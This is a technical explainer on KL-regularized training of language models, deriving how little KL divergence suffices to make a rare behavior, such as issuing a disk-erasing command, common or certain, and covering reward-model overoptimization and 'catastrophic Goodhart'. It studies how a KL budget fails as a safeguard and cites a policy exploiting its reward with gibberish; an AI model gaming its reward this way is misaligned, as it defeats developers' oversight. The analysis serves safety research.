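# How much KL divergence it takes to make a rare behavior near-certain

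## What are a reference policy, a KL budget and a rare behavior?

KL regularization is a way of training a policy, such as a language model, to score well on a reward without straying far from an older policy that its developers trust more. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, measures how far the policy strays. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method, already used in sequence generation, to pretrained language models, and it has been a standard part of their training for most of the time since. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) named their paper, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, after the rule that the method is meant to enforce.

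### Policies, references and events

In this report, a policy is a probability distribution over whole outputs, given a prompt or a situation. An output is the complete response for a chatbot, or the complete sequence of actions for an agent that operates a computer. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using a new distribution over the next token at each step. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens produced at each step gives the probability of the full text.

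The number of possible outputs is very large even for short texts. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had a version of GPT-2 continue book excerpts by 24 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,257. That allows roughly 10^113 different continuations, nearly all of them nonsense with negligible probability.

The reference policy is the fixed policy from which we measure another policy's divergence. In language-model training, it is usually the model just before reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for example, used a model trained to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Cohen and colleagues require a trusted reference policy only to avoid the particular bad outcomes one is worried about, not to behave well in every respect.

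An event is a set of outputs that share a property, such as "the response contains a destructive command". Cohen and colleagues give the example of an action that will likely have the effect of sending an email to the White House. An event has probability p under the reference policy and q under the new policy. Each is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs in the set, so an event can contain a huge number of differently worded outputs and still be rare. A rare behavior is an event with a small p, and it can be harmful or desirable. For example, a response that wipes a disk and an unusually elegant proof can both be one-in-a-billion outputs.

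### Density ratio, KL divergence and max-divergence

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to free up space on a laptop, and the assistant has only three possible responses: explain how to empty the trash, recommend removing unused programs, or give a command that erases the disk. The reference policy gives the disk-erasing command once in a million responses.

One new policy, the "spiked" policy, gives the disk-erasing command once in a thousand responses and takes the extra probability from the advice about unused programs. Another, the "shifted" policy, gives the command exactly as rarely as the reference does but recommends emptying the trash somewhat more often. An output's density ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference.

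| Response | Reference | Spiked policy | Density ratio, spiked | Shifted policy | Density ratio, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the trash | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.17 |
| Remove unused programs | 0.399999 | 0.399 | 0.9975 | 0.299999 | 0.75 |
| Erase the disk | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1 |

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, where the average runs over outputs of the new policy:

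KL(policy || reference) = sum over outputs y of policy(y) × log( policy(y) / reference(y) )

For the spiked policy, emptying the trash contributes nothing, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. Removing programs contributes 0.399 × log 0.9975, or about −0.0010. Erasing the disk contributes 0.001 × log 1,000, or about 0.0069. The total is 0.0059.

For the shifted policy, the three contributions are 0.7 × log 1.17 ≈ 0.1079, 0.3 × log 0.75 ≈ −0.0863, and zero, which sum to 0.0216.

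By this measure, the policy that talks a little more about the trash is over three times as far from the reference as the policy that erases disks a thousand times as often. The disk-erasing term is small because the logarithm turns a factor of 1,000 into 6.9, and the average then weights that 6.9 by how often the new policy gives the response, which is still only once in a thousand.

Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio over all outputs, with no averaging. It ranks the two policies in the toy example in the opposite order from KL divergence, giving 6.9 (log 1,000) for the spiked policy and 0.15 (log 1.17) for the shifted one. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, treat both quantities as Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a parameter called the order. KL divergence has order 1 and max-divergence has order infinity.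 The divergence never falls as the order rises, so KL divergence can never exceed max-divergence, and for the spiked policy it is more than a thousand times smaller.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(policy || reference), which machine-learning papers often call the "reverse" KL, averages over the new policy's outputs. It is infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an output that the reference could never produce. But a reference language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every string some probability, however tiny, so very few outputs are strictly impossible.

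All the numbers above are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A density ratio of 2 corresponds to one bit, and a ratio of about 2.72 corresponds to one nat. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.72, so ten nats correspond to a ratio of about 22,000.

Cohen and colleagues explain KL divergence by imagining an observer who reads outputs and tries to work out which of two policies wrote them. If the new policy wrote them, the KL divergence is the expected evidence per output in favor of that policy. The spiked policy's KL divergence is 0.0059 nats per response, so the observer needs about 170 responses, on average, to collect one nat. All the evidence for the spiked policy comes from the rare response that erases the disk. The other two responses either provide no evidence or very slightly favor the wrong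 policy.

Real systems have too many possible outputs to compute the sum, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). The simplest method is to draw outputs from the new policy, score each one under both policies, and average the difference in log-probability. This estimate is correct on average, but a finite batch can easily miss a rare output. About three in four batches of 256 responses from the spiked policy don't contain the disk-erasing command, and the divergence estimated from those batches is slightly below zero.

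### Budgets and penalties

Developers can use KL divergence to restrain a policy in two ways, and it is easy to run them together.

A KL budget is a fixed upper limit on the KL divergence over a whole output. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines the training problem as finding the policy with the highest expected score from a learned reward, among all policies whose KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts, is at most K.

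A KL penalty sets no limit. It subtracts the divergence from the reward, weighted by a coefficient beta, so that training maximizes

expected reward − beta × KL(policy || reference)

A larger beta penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily, but a big enough gain in reward can outweigh the penalty for a departure of any size. The final divergence depends on the reward and the details of the run as well as on beta. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models with the same beta but different random seeds, the models sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare.

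Their remedy was to pick a target divergence and adjust beta during training, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below, by at most 2 percent per update. The targets were 10 nats for a task that rewarded cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for one that rewarded vivid description. For summarization they went back to a fixed beta, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Such a target behaves roughly like a budget once training has settled, though the policy can overshoot it for a while. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also treat capping the KL divergence, or steering it to a finite target, as a separate case from applying a plain penalty, because the optimal policies can differ.

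### What the regularization is for

The main reason for the KL penalty is that the reward is usually wrong somewhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, and the policy then trains to raise the predicted score. The reward model is only reliable on text resembling what it saw during its own training. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as limiting the damage from the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues similarly say that it keeps the policy from drifting toward outputs unlike those the reward model has seen, and add that it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

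Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, while people judged only its style. When they trained a model without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, it answered unrelated story openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and the classifier rated such output 99.97 percent positive. Adding a bonus for varied output only made the gibberish more varied.

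Failures are usually less blatant than that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the milder kind, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and training smaller proxy models on its labels. As training against a proxy moved the policy further from its starting point, the policy's gold score first rose and then fell. That curve is the best empirical argument for a budget, since it suggests stopping near the top. Aouad and colleagues' analysis of where the top lies finds that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, and the logarithm of that is about 12.6 nats.

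The curve and the formula used to choose a KL budget both concern the average quality of outputs. Neither accounts for how often the policy does the worst thing it could do, so we can't tell from the average whether a budget that is right for it is also right for the rare event.

How widely developers still use the penalty depends on the type of training. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models had KL regularization. Since then, much of the effort has moved to tasks where a program checks the answer, and such programs are harder to fool than learned reward models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, keeps the KL term in its training objective but recommends a weak one, or none, for domains such as mathematics. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for training agents without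 it. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no reference policy at all. Lambert's own group, working on agents that use a command line, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the group's final recipe omits the penalty. Aouad and colleagues, writing in September 2026, nonetheless call a preset divergence budget the consensus recipe against over-optimization. The two accounts are consistent if that consensus applies to learned rewards, the setting that Aouad and colleagues study.

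### How often may a rare behavior happen within the budget?

Many people assume that a KL budget guards against rare disasters as well as drops in average quality. Cohen and colleagues describe in their introduction the intuition that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy, regularization ensures it stays very unlikely. They favor KL divergence over simpler distances because raising an action from a minute probability to a substantial one incurs a high KL penalty, while a measure based only on the difference between the two probabilities may penalize it little.

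We need to quantify this intuition before anyone can rely on it. If the reference policy does something once in a billion outputs, how often can a policy within the KL budget do it?

For a limit on max-divergence the answer is immediate. If no output may become more than C times as likely as under the reference, then no event may either, because the probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. A max-divergence limit of 10 nats means a C of about 22,000, so the one-in-a-billion behavior can rise to about one in 45,000 and no further. (Quantilizers, policies that sample from the best-scoring fraction of the reference's outputs, obey a limit of this type by construction.)

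A KL budget of 10 nats gives no such multiplier because it limits only an average, and the toy example showed that a thousandfold increase can add very little to an average. Gao and colleagues remarked in passing that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. The minimum KL divergence needed to make a behavior certain is exactly log(1/p) nats, where p is its probability under the reference policy, or about 21 nats for a one-in-a-billion behavior.

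## How many nats does it take to make a rare behavior certain, or merely common?

We derive the required KL divergence by splitting the possible outputs into those that show the behavior and those that don't, then calculating how much each group contributes.

### Splitting the divergence

The probability of any output in the event under the new policy is q, the probability of the whole event, times the output's share of the event's probability. Under the reference, it is p times the output's share there. The density ratio is therefore q/p times the ratio of the two shares, and its log is log(q/p) plus the log of the ratio of shares. The same holds outside the event, with 1 − q and 1 − p in place of q and p.

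A fraction q of the new policy's outputs fall in the event and the rest fall outside it, so averaging gives

KL(policy || reference) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q × D_in + (1 − q) × D_out

D_in is the KL divergence between the two policies after we restrict each to outputs in the event and rescale its probabilities to sum to 1. D_out is the same quantity for outputs outside the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity in developing a method for estimating how often a language model produces a very rare behavior.

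The first two terms depend only on p and q. Their sum, which we call the two-outcome term, is the KL divergence between two distributions over the outcomes "event" and "no event". The other two terms measure distortion, meaning changes in the relative frequency of outputs within each group.

In the laptop example, the shifted policy erases disks exactly as often as the reference does, so its two-outcome term is zero and all of its 0.0216 nats are distortion outside the event. The spiked policy has less than a millionth of a nat of distortion, and its two-outcome term accounts for the rest of its 0.0059 nats. It has some distortion because its extra probability of erasing disks came from only one of the harmless responses. Taking it from both in proportion would have given a slightly lower KL divergence.

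### The cheapest policy

A KL divergence is never negative, so distortion can only add to the total. The two-outcome term is therefore the smallest KL divergence with which any policy can raise an event's probability from p to q.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) gets the same lower bound from the data-processing inequality, the rule that transforming data can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. If the observer trying to work out which policy wrote the outputs learns only whether each output is in the event, the expected evidence is the two-outcome term, which can't be more than the expected evidence from reading the outputs in full.

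The conditioned policy is the reference restricted to outputs in the event and rescaled. One way to sample from it is to keep drawing from the reference until an output in the event turns up. The policy that reaches this minimum samples from the conditioned policy with probability q, and otherwise from the reference restricted to outputs outside the event. Every output in the event becomes q/p times as likely as before, and every other output becomes (1 − q)/(1 − p) times as likely. The relative probabilities within each group don't change, so both distortion terms are zero.

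The behavior is certain when q is 1. The second term then disappears and the first becomes log(1/p). The mixture is the conditioned policy in this case, and every output it can produce has a density ratio of 1/p, so the average log of that ratio is also log(1/p).

Conditioning the reference policy on the event is the only way to make the event certain with a divergence of just log(1/p). *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) shows that if a distribution never leaves the event, its divergence from the reference is log(1/p) plus its divergence from the conditioned distribution. The paper is about conditioning on events of probability zero, not language models, and it presents this result as a classical fact. Lecture notes for a 2016 information theory course at MIT use the same formula to bound the probability that an average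 exceeds a threshold.

The extra divergence can be substantial. Suppose a trained policy always shows the behavior in one wording, and this wording makes up a thousandth of the behavior's probability under the reference. D_in is then log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Making a one-in-a-billion behavior certain takes 27.6 nats with this policy, compared with 20.7 with the conditioned policy.

### The price list

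This table gives the least KL divergence, in nats, that raises an event from its reference probability p to a new probability q.

| New probability q | p = one in a thousand | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 | 2.44 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 6.21 | 9.67 | 13.12 |
| 90% | 5.89 | 12.11 | 18.33 | 24.54 |
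| 99% | 6.78 | 13.62 | 20.46 | 27.30 |
| Certain | 6.91 | 13.82 | 20.72 | 27.63 |

Raising a one-in-a-billion behavior to 10 percent takes 1.75 nats, less than a tenth of what certainty takes. Each output that shows the behavior becomes 100 million times as likely, and the natural logarithm of that is 18.4, so a max-divergence limit would have to be at least 18.4 nats to allow it. But only a tenth of the new policy's outputs show the behavior, so they contribute 1.84 nats to the average. The other nine tenths are each 0.9 times as likely as before, which contributes −0.09 nats.

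Each additional percentage point takes more nats as the behavior's probability, q, rises. The first 0.15 nats can raise it from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a ten-million-fold increase. Going from 90 percent to certainty takes another 2.4 nats, which is more than it takes to go from one in a billion to 10 percent.

The KL divergence needed to make a behavior certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, because probabilities multiply while KL divergence adds. If we toss thirty fair coins together, they all land heads about once in a billion rounds. Rigging one coin so that it always lands heads takes log 2, or 0.69 nats, so rigging all thirty takes 20.8 nats. Adding another coin halves the chance that they all land heads, but rigging it takes only another 0.69 nats. Similarly, a behavior that is a thousand times rarer takes just 6.9 nats more to make certain.

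In the coin example, distorting the other rounds can add many nats. The smallest KL divergence that gives thirty heads in a tenth of the rounds is 1.75 nats. We reach it by picking a tenth of the rounds at random, rigging every coin in those to land heads, and leaving the coins fair in the rest. If we instead bias every coin in every round to land heads 92.6 percent of the time, we also get thirty heads in a tenth of the rounds, but the divergence is 12.9 nats because the other rounds now contain far more heads than fair coins would give.

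An event can matter without becoming common if its score is high enough. When scores are heavy-tailed, extremely high values aren't very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion post to the paper by Kwa and colleagues, shows that a new distribution can then have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the chance that the reference's score exceeds t is 1/t² for any t above 1, which makes the average score 2. The chance of a score above 1,000 is then one in a million. Raising that chance to 1 percent takes 0.08 nats and brings the average to at least 10. Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also brings the average to at least 10, but takes only 0.00015 nats.

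### How common can the behavior get within a given budget?

A developer who has already fixed a budget needs to read the price list the other way, from nats to probabilities. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short formula for this. In the two-outcome term, the part q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q) can't fall below −log 2, the value it takes when q is one half. The part −(1 − q) log(1 − p) can't be negative, so we can drop it. What remains is that the divergence is at least q log(1/p) − log 2. With a budget of K nats, therefore,

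q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p)

This is a version of Fano's inequality, which statisticians use to prove that no method can get its error rate below a certain level. For a one-in-a-billion behavior, it compares with the exact maximum as follows.

| Budget in nats | Highest possible q, exact | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0096% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
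| 1 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 26.9% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The formula is very accurate around 10 nats and poor below 1 nat. With a budget of zero it gives 3.3 percent, but the true answer is one in a billion. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also prove that q is at most p plus the square root of K/log(1/p), for any p below about 13 percent. That bound shrinks to p as the budget shrinks to zero, but at 0.01 nats it gives 2.2 percent, nearly thirty times the exact figure. For small budgets it's better to solve the two-outcome formula numerically.

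Making the behavior rarer lowers the ceiling only slightly, because p enters it only through its logarithm. With a 10-nat budget, a one-in-a-million behavior can reach 76 percent, a one-in-a-billion behavior 52 percent, and a one-in-a-trillion behavior 39 percent. The budget guarantees that a behavior stays below 1 percent only if its reference probability is below about 10^−437. A single long text can be that improbable, but a behavior's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that displays it.

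Nobody could confirm such a probability by sampling. If a developer draws a million outputs from the reference and none of them shows the behavior, the developer can be 95 percent confident that p is below about three in a million. If training is limited to 10 nats of KL divergence, that bound guarantees only that the trained policy shows the behavior in at most 82 percent of outputs. Ten times as many clean samples would raise the lower bound on the KL divergence needed for certainty by 2.3 nats. Measuring a small p is harder than bounding it. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 billion samples by simple counting.

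We can also solve the inequality for p, the reference's probability of showing the behavior, as the MIT notes do. If a policy within K nats of the reference shows the behavior with probability q, then p is at least exp(−(K + log 2)/q). For example, if a policy 10 nats from the reference shows the behavior half the time, the reference must show it with a probability of at least about one in two billion. So a frequent behavior at a modest KL divergence is evidence that the reference was already capable of it, though perhaps too rarely for any test to have caught it.

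### Do unlikely outcomes stay very unlikely?

The price list lets us test the introductory statement by Cohen and colleagues that KL regularization keeps unlikely bad outcomes very unlikely.

The statement is true of impossible outcomes, since giving them any probability would make the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outputs to others. It is an advantage, but very few outputs are strictly impossible for a language model.

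The statement also holds for very small budgets. With a budget of 0.001 nats, a one-in-a-billion behavior stays rarer than one in 10,000, which I think most people would call very unlikely.

 Keeping it within ten times its original frequency takes a far smaller budget, about 14 billionths of a nat.

The statement is false at a few nats. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, which would let a one-in-a-billion behavior reach a probability of 32 percent and 52 percent, respectively. In an experiment where a language model played a teacher, Cohen and colleagues themselves set budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, and 20 nats is enough for the same behavior to reach 97 percent.

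KL divergence is more sensitive to rare events than simpler distances are. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 10 percent moves about as much probability as raising another's from 40 to 50 percent, so the total variation distance is about the same for both changes. But the first change takes at least 1.75 nats, more than eighty times the minimum of 0.02 nats for the second. Even so, 1.75 nats is a small part of a 10-nat limit.

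The sentence only motivates the method and doesn't specify a KL budget, and most of the paper argues against relying on it. That argument is about a base policy that imitates a trusted person. The imitator can't rule out everything the person would never do, so it gives some of those actions a meaningful probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase. The two-outcome formula raises a separate problem, which remains even if the reference is the trusted person. A policy that always wipes a disk is only 20.7 nats away from a person who would do it once in a billion times.

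Cohen and colleagues use similar arithmetic to interpret their experiment, in which the teacher learned to say nothing at all. They note that e^10 is about 22,000, and doubt that a teacher repeatedly responds to a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They therefore guess that the trained model is more than 10 nats from the human data, although it is within 10 nats of the base model. The guess may well be right, but the figure of 22,000 supports it only if the trained model shows the behavior in nearly every conversation. If it did so in only half of them, the behavior would have to occur in fewer than about one in two billion human conversations for the formula to imply a divergence above 10 nats.

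### What the budget permits and what training does

These figures are all limits on what a policy within the budget could do, but they don't predict whether training will move toward the rare behavior. That depends first on the reward. If the behavior doesn't raise the score, making it more common uses up divergence that could have raised the score some other way.

Training also changes other things, such as tone, length and formatting, and those changes use up part of the budget, so the limits in the table are somewhat pessimistic. The guarantee still fails, though. If those changes took 8 nats of a 10-nat budget, the remaining 2 would be enough to raise a one-in-a-billion behavior to about one output in nine.

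The larger obstacle is finding the behavior. Reinforcement learning relies on outputs the policy has sampled, and a run that draws ten million outputs from the reference has about a 1 percent chance of including a one-in-a-billion event. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to make rare events frequent enough to measure. A signal that only records whether the event happened provides almost no information for training when nearly every sample is a miss.

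They solved this by training on a substitute score that also varies among the misses. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, they suggest scoring the delete command alone, since the full event can't happen without it. With these substitute scores, their method worked on events as rare as one in a billion. An ordinary reward model could provide a similar signal by accident if it gives slightly higher scores to outputs that are partway to the rare behavior.

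## Does a KL penalty hold a rare behavior down when there is no fixed budget?

A KL penalty sets no limit on divergence, so the probability of a rare behavior depends on how much extra reward it earns. We can calculate this probability exactly for the policy that best balances reward against divergence. As the extra reward increases, the probability stays tiny over a wide range, then rises to near-certainty over a narrow one.

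### The best policy under a penalty

To get the policy that maximizes expected reward minus beta times KL, we multiply each output's reference probability by exp(reward/beta), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to 1:

tilted(y) = reference(y) × exp( reward(y) / beta ) / Z

Lambert calls this policy the reward-tilted reference. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves in a few lines that no other policy does as well. Take any policy and write out its KL divergence from the tilted one. Substituting the formula above into the logarithm gives

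KL(policy || tilted) = KL(policy || reference) − (expected reward) / beta + log Z

and rearranging gives

expected reward − beta × KL(policy || reference) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy || tilted)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, log Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the last term is zero, which happens only if the policy is the tilted reference. The proof requires Z to be finite, which Dymetman ensures by assuming that the reward has an upper bound.

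*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

Outputs with equal rewards get equal multipliers, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, because Z cancels any constant added to every reward.

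### From negligible to near-certain

Suppose every output in an event earns D more reward than every output outside it. Tilting multiplies the event's odds by exp(D/beta), so its new probability is

q = p exp(D/beta) / (1 − p + p exp(D/beta))

This table shows what happens to a one-in-a-billion event as its reward advantage grows, with beta at 0.1. The last column gives the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference.

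| Reward advantage D | D/beta | New probability q | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.002% | 0.0002 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 0.9% | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 18 | 6.2% | 1.05 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 33% | 6.14 |
| 2.07 | 20.7 | 50% | 9.67 |
| 2.2 | 22 | 78% | 15.7 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 98.6% | 20.4 |
| 3.0 | 30 | 99.99% | 20.7 |

The event's probability reaches one half when D/beta equals log((1 − p)/p). For a rare event, this is almost exactly log(1/p), the KL divergence in nats needed to make the event certain. Making it certain raises the expected reward by D and the penalty by beta × log(1/p), so the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty only when D/beta is greater than log(1/p).

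The change is abrupt because extra reward raises the logarithm of the odds at a steady rate, and most of that rise happens while the event is still too rare to notice. With a reward advantage of 1.0, the event happens about once in 45,000 outputs, so a developer who samples 10,000 of them will probably see none. If the developer then halves beta to 0.05, the event's probability jumps to 33 percent. According to Lambert, the current open-instruct training code uses a fixed beta of 0.05.

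Rarity offers little protection here either. With a beta of 0.1, making a behavior a thousand times rarer raises the reward advantage it needs to reach a given probability by only 0.69. With the beta of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a one-in-a-billion behavior needs an advantage of only 0.62 to reach a probability of one half.

Dymetman derives the same switch formula for training with a program that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, where the rare behavior is the one developers want. He points out that the same beta has very different effects on different reference policies. To make 90 percent of answers correct, beta has to be 0.45 if the reference is right half the time and 0.23 if it is right a tenth of the time. By the same formula, a reference that is right once in a billion attempts needs a beta of 0.044. The penalty suppresses a disastrous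 action and a correct proof equally if they are equally rare under the reference and earn the same reward.

### Competition from other outputs

In real training, outputs outside the event also differ in reward, so the event competes for probability with the higher-reward ordinary outputs. Suppose the ordinary rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and beta is again 0.1. Tilting the ordinary outputs alone toward higher reward would raise their average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of 50 nats. The one-in-a-billion event now needs a reward about 7.1 above the old average to reach a probability of one half, compared with 2.07 when the ordinary outputs all had the same reward.

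Competition from ordinary outputs helps hold the event down, though less than one might expect. The event scores only 7.1, while the ordinary outputs score 10 on average, but it takes 20.7 nats of KL divergence and they take 50. After the penalty is subtracted, both score about 5.

Real models also can't represent every policy. The tilted reference spreads an event's probability over all its wordings, but one wording may be much easier for a language model to learn. Dymetman shows this with a toy model that generates three-symbol strings and is rewarded when the first and last symbols match. Nine strings qualify, but the model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. With beta at 0.1, training put 97 percent of the probability on a single string. In the earlier example of a behavior that always appears in one wording, certainty took 27.6 nats, so at the same beta the reward advantage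 would have to exceed 2.76 to outweigh the penalty.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that even without this limitation, the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability when the penalty is weak.

### When the penalty does give a guarantee

If all rewards lie within a known range of width R, no output becomes more than exp(R/beta) times as likely under the tilted reference as it was before, because Z is at least exp(lowest reward/beta). For a checker that gives 0 or 1, a beta of 0.1 therefore limits the max-divergence to 10 nats. This keeps a one-in-a-billion event below one in 45,000, while a KL budget of 10 nats would allow it to reach 52 percent.

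This guarantee applies only to the optimal policy, so a policy partway through training may not obey it. It also weakens exponentially as beta falls. At a beta of 0.05 the cap is 485 million, which is almost no protection for a one-in-a-billion event. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar pattern for checkers that make mistakes. When the mistakes favor bad answers on balance, training without a penalty drives the probability of a bad answer to 1. Any positive beta keeps that probability below 1, but it can get arbitrarily close to 1 as beta shrinks.

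Developers can also change the reward. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a fixed amount C from the reward of every response labeled unsafe, so the best policy multiplies an unsafe response's reference probability by exp((reward − C)/beta). In our example, an event with a reward advantage of 2.5 has a probability of 98.6 percent, and setting C to 2 lowers that to about one in 7 million. The change in reward causes the entire drop, while the KL penalty resists pushing the event below its reference probability.

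A very large C made training numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues use a moderate C and edit the data. They swap the preference when people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and drop the pair when both responses are unsafe. The whole method depends on someone having labeled the behavior. Their training set has about 27,000 pairs of responses, so a one-in-a-billion behavior would almost certainly be missing unless someone had searched for examples.

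### Adjusting beta to reach a target

The best policy for a given beta is also the best policy for some KL budget. If it ends up K nats from the reference, no other policy within K nats earns as much reward, as *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) proves for a system that recommends products. But nobody knows K in advance. In the table above, beta stays at 0.1 while K runs from 0.0002 to 20.7 nats, depending on how much reward the rare event earns.

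An adaptive beta changes during training to keep the KL near a fixed target K. In the rule that Ziegler and colleagues used, each update computes the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, and clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies beta by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped error. If the measured KL is 11 nats and the target is 10, beta rises by 1 percent. Even when the KL is far above its target, beta rises by only 2 percent per update, so it takes about 35 updates to double.

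Once the KL settles at the target, the penalty acts as a fixed budget, and the size of the reward no longer matters. If a one-in-a-billion event is the only thing that earns extra reward, a 10-nat target raises its probability to 52 percent whether its advantage is 2 or 200. Beta settles at about 0.096 for an advantage of 2 and 9.6 for an advantage of 200.

Adapting beta protects against enormous rewards, but it can make modest ones more dangerous. With beta fixed at 1, the probability of an event with an advantage of 2 would stay below one in 100 million. Because the KL would start near zero, an adaptive rule with the same initial beta would keep cutting beta until the divergence reached 10 nats. In practice, other improvements would probably use up much of that divergence first.

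Adaptive rules have since become less popular. Lambert notes that practitioners have returned to a small fixed beta, when they use a penalty at all, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

### Unbounded reward at almost no divergence

So far, each event has had a fixed reward advantage. Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when rewards have no ceiling and the reference occasionally produces extremely high ones. They call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that this chance times exp(at) goes to infinity as t grows, for every a > 0. They prove that if the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has as high an average reward as we like at as small a KL divergence as we like. The earlier heavy-tailed example is a special case of this theorem.

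The proof constructs such a policy using a high reward threshold t, which the reference exceeds with probability p. It scales up the probabilities of outputs with rewards above t until they total c/t, and scales down the rest to compensate. These outputs each have a reward above t and appear c/t of the time, so they raise the average reward by at least about c.

The KL divergence is at most (c/t) × log(1/p). Because the tail is heavy, p exceeds exp(−a·t) for any positive a once t is large enough. Then log(1/p) is less than a·t, and the divergence is less than a·c. We can make a as small as we like, so the divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at c or more. The theorem holds because log(1/p) grows more slowly than the reward in a heavy tail.

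The next table applies the construction to three kinds of tail. It gives the KL divergence, in nats, needed to raise the chance of a reward above t to 1/t. This increase adds at least about 1 to the average reward in all three cases.

| Threshold t | Power-law tail, p = 1/t² | Exponential tail, p = exp(−t) | Bell curve with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 | 50 |
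| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 500 |

With the power law, reaching further into the tail takes less KL divergence. With an exponential tail, the divergence needed levels off at about 1 nat, and with a bell curve it becomes prohibitively large. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward, and that the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For a bell curve, a policy K nats from the reference can raise the average by at most the square root of 2K standard deviations, or about 4.5 at 10 nats.

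The result also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. So we can choose the distribution over complete texts, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce it.

Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can get very high measured reward with almost no divergence from the reference, while its true quality is barely better than the reference's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If instead both are light-tailed and independent, and true quality has no upper limit, the average true quality of the best policy rises without limit as beta, the penalty's weight, approaches zero.

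We can't tell from either result how common a particular rare behavior will become. Light tails limit the average reward, but the behavior still went from 0.9 to 98.6 percent with a reward advantage of only 2.5. In the heavy-tail proof, extreme outputs stay rare, and the policies become harder to tell from the reference as t grows.
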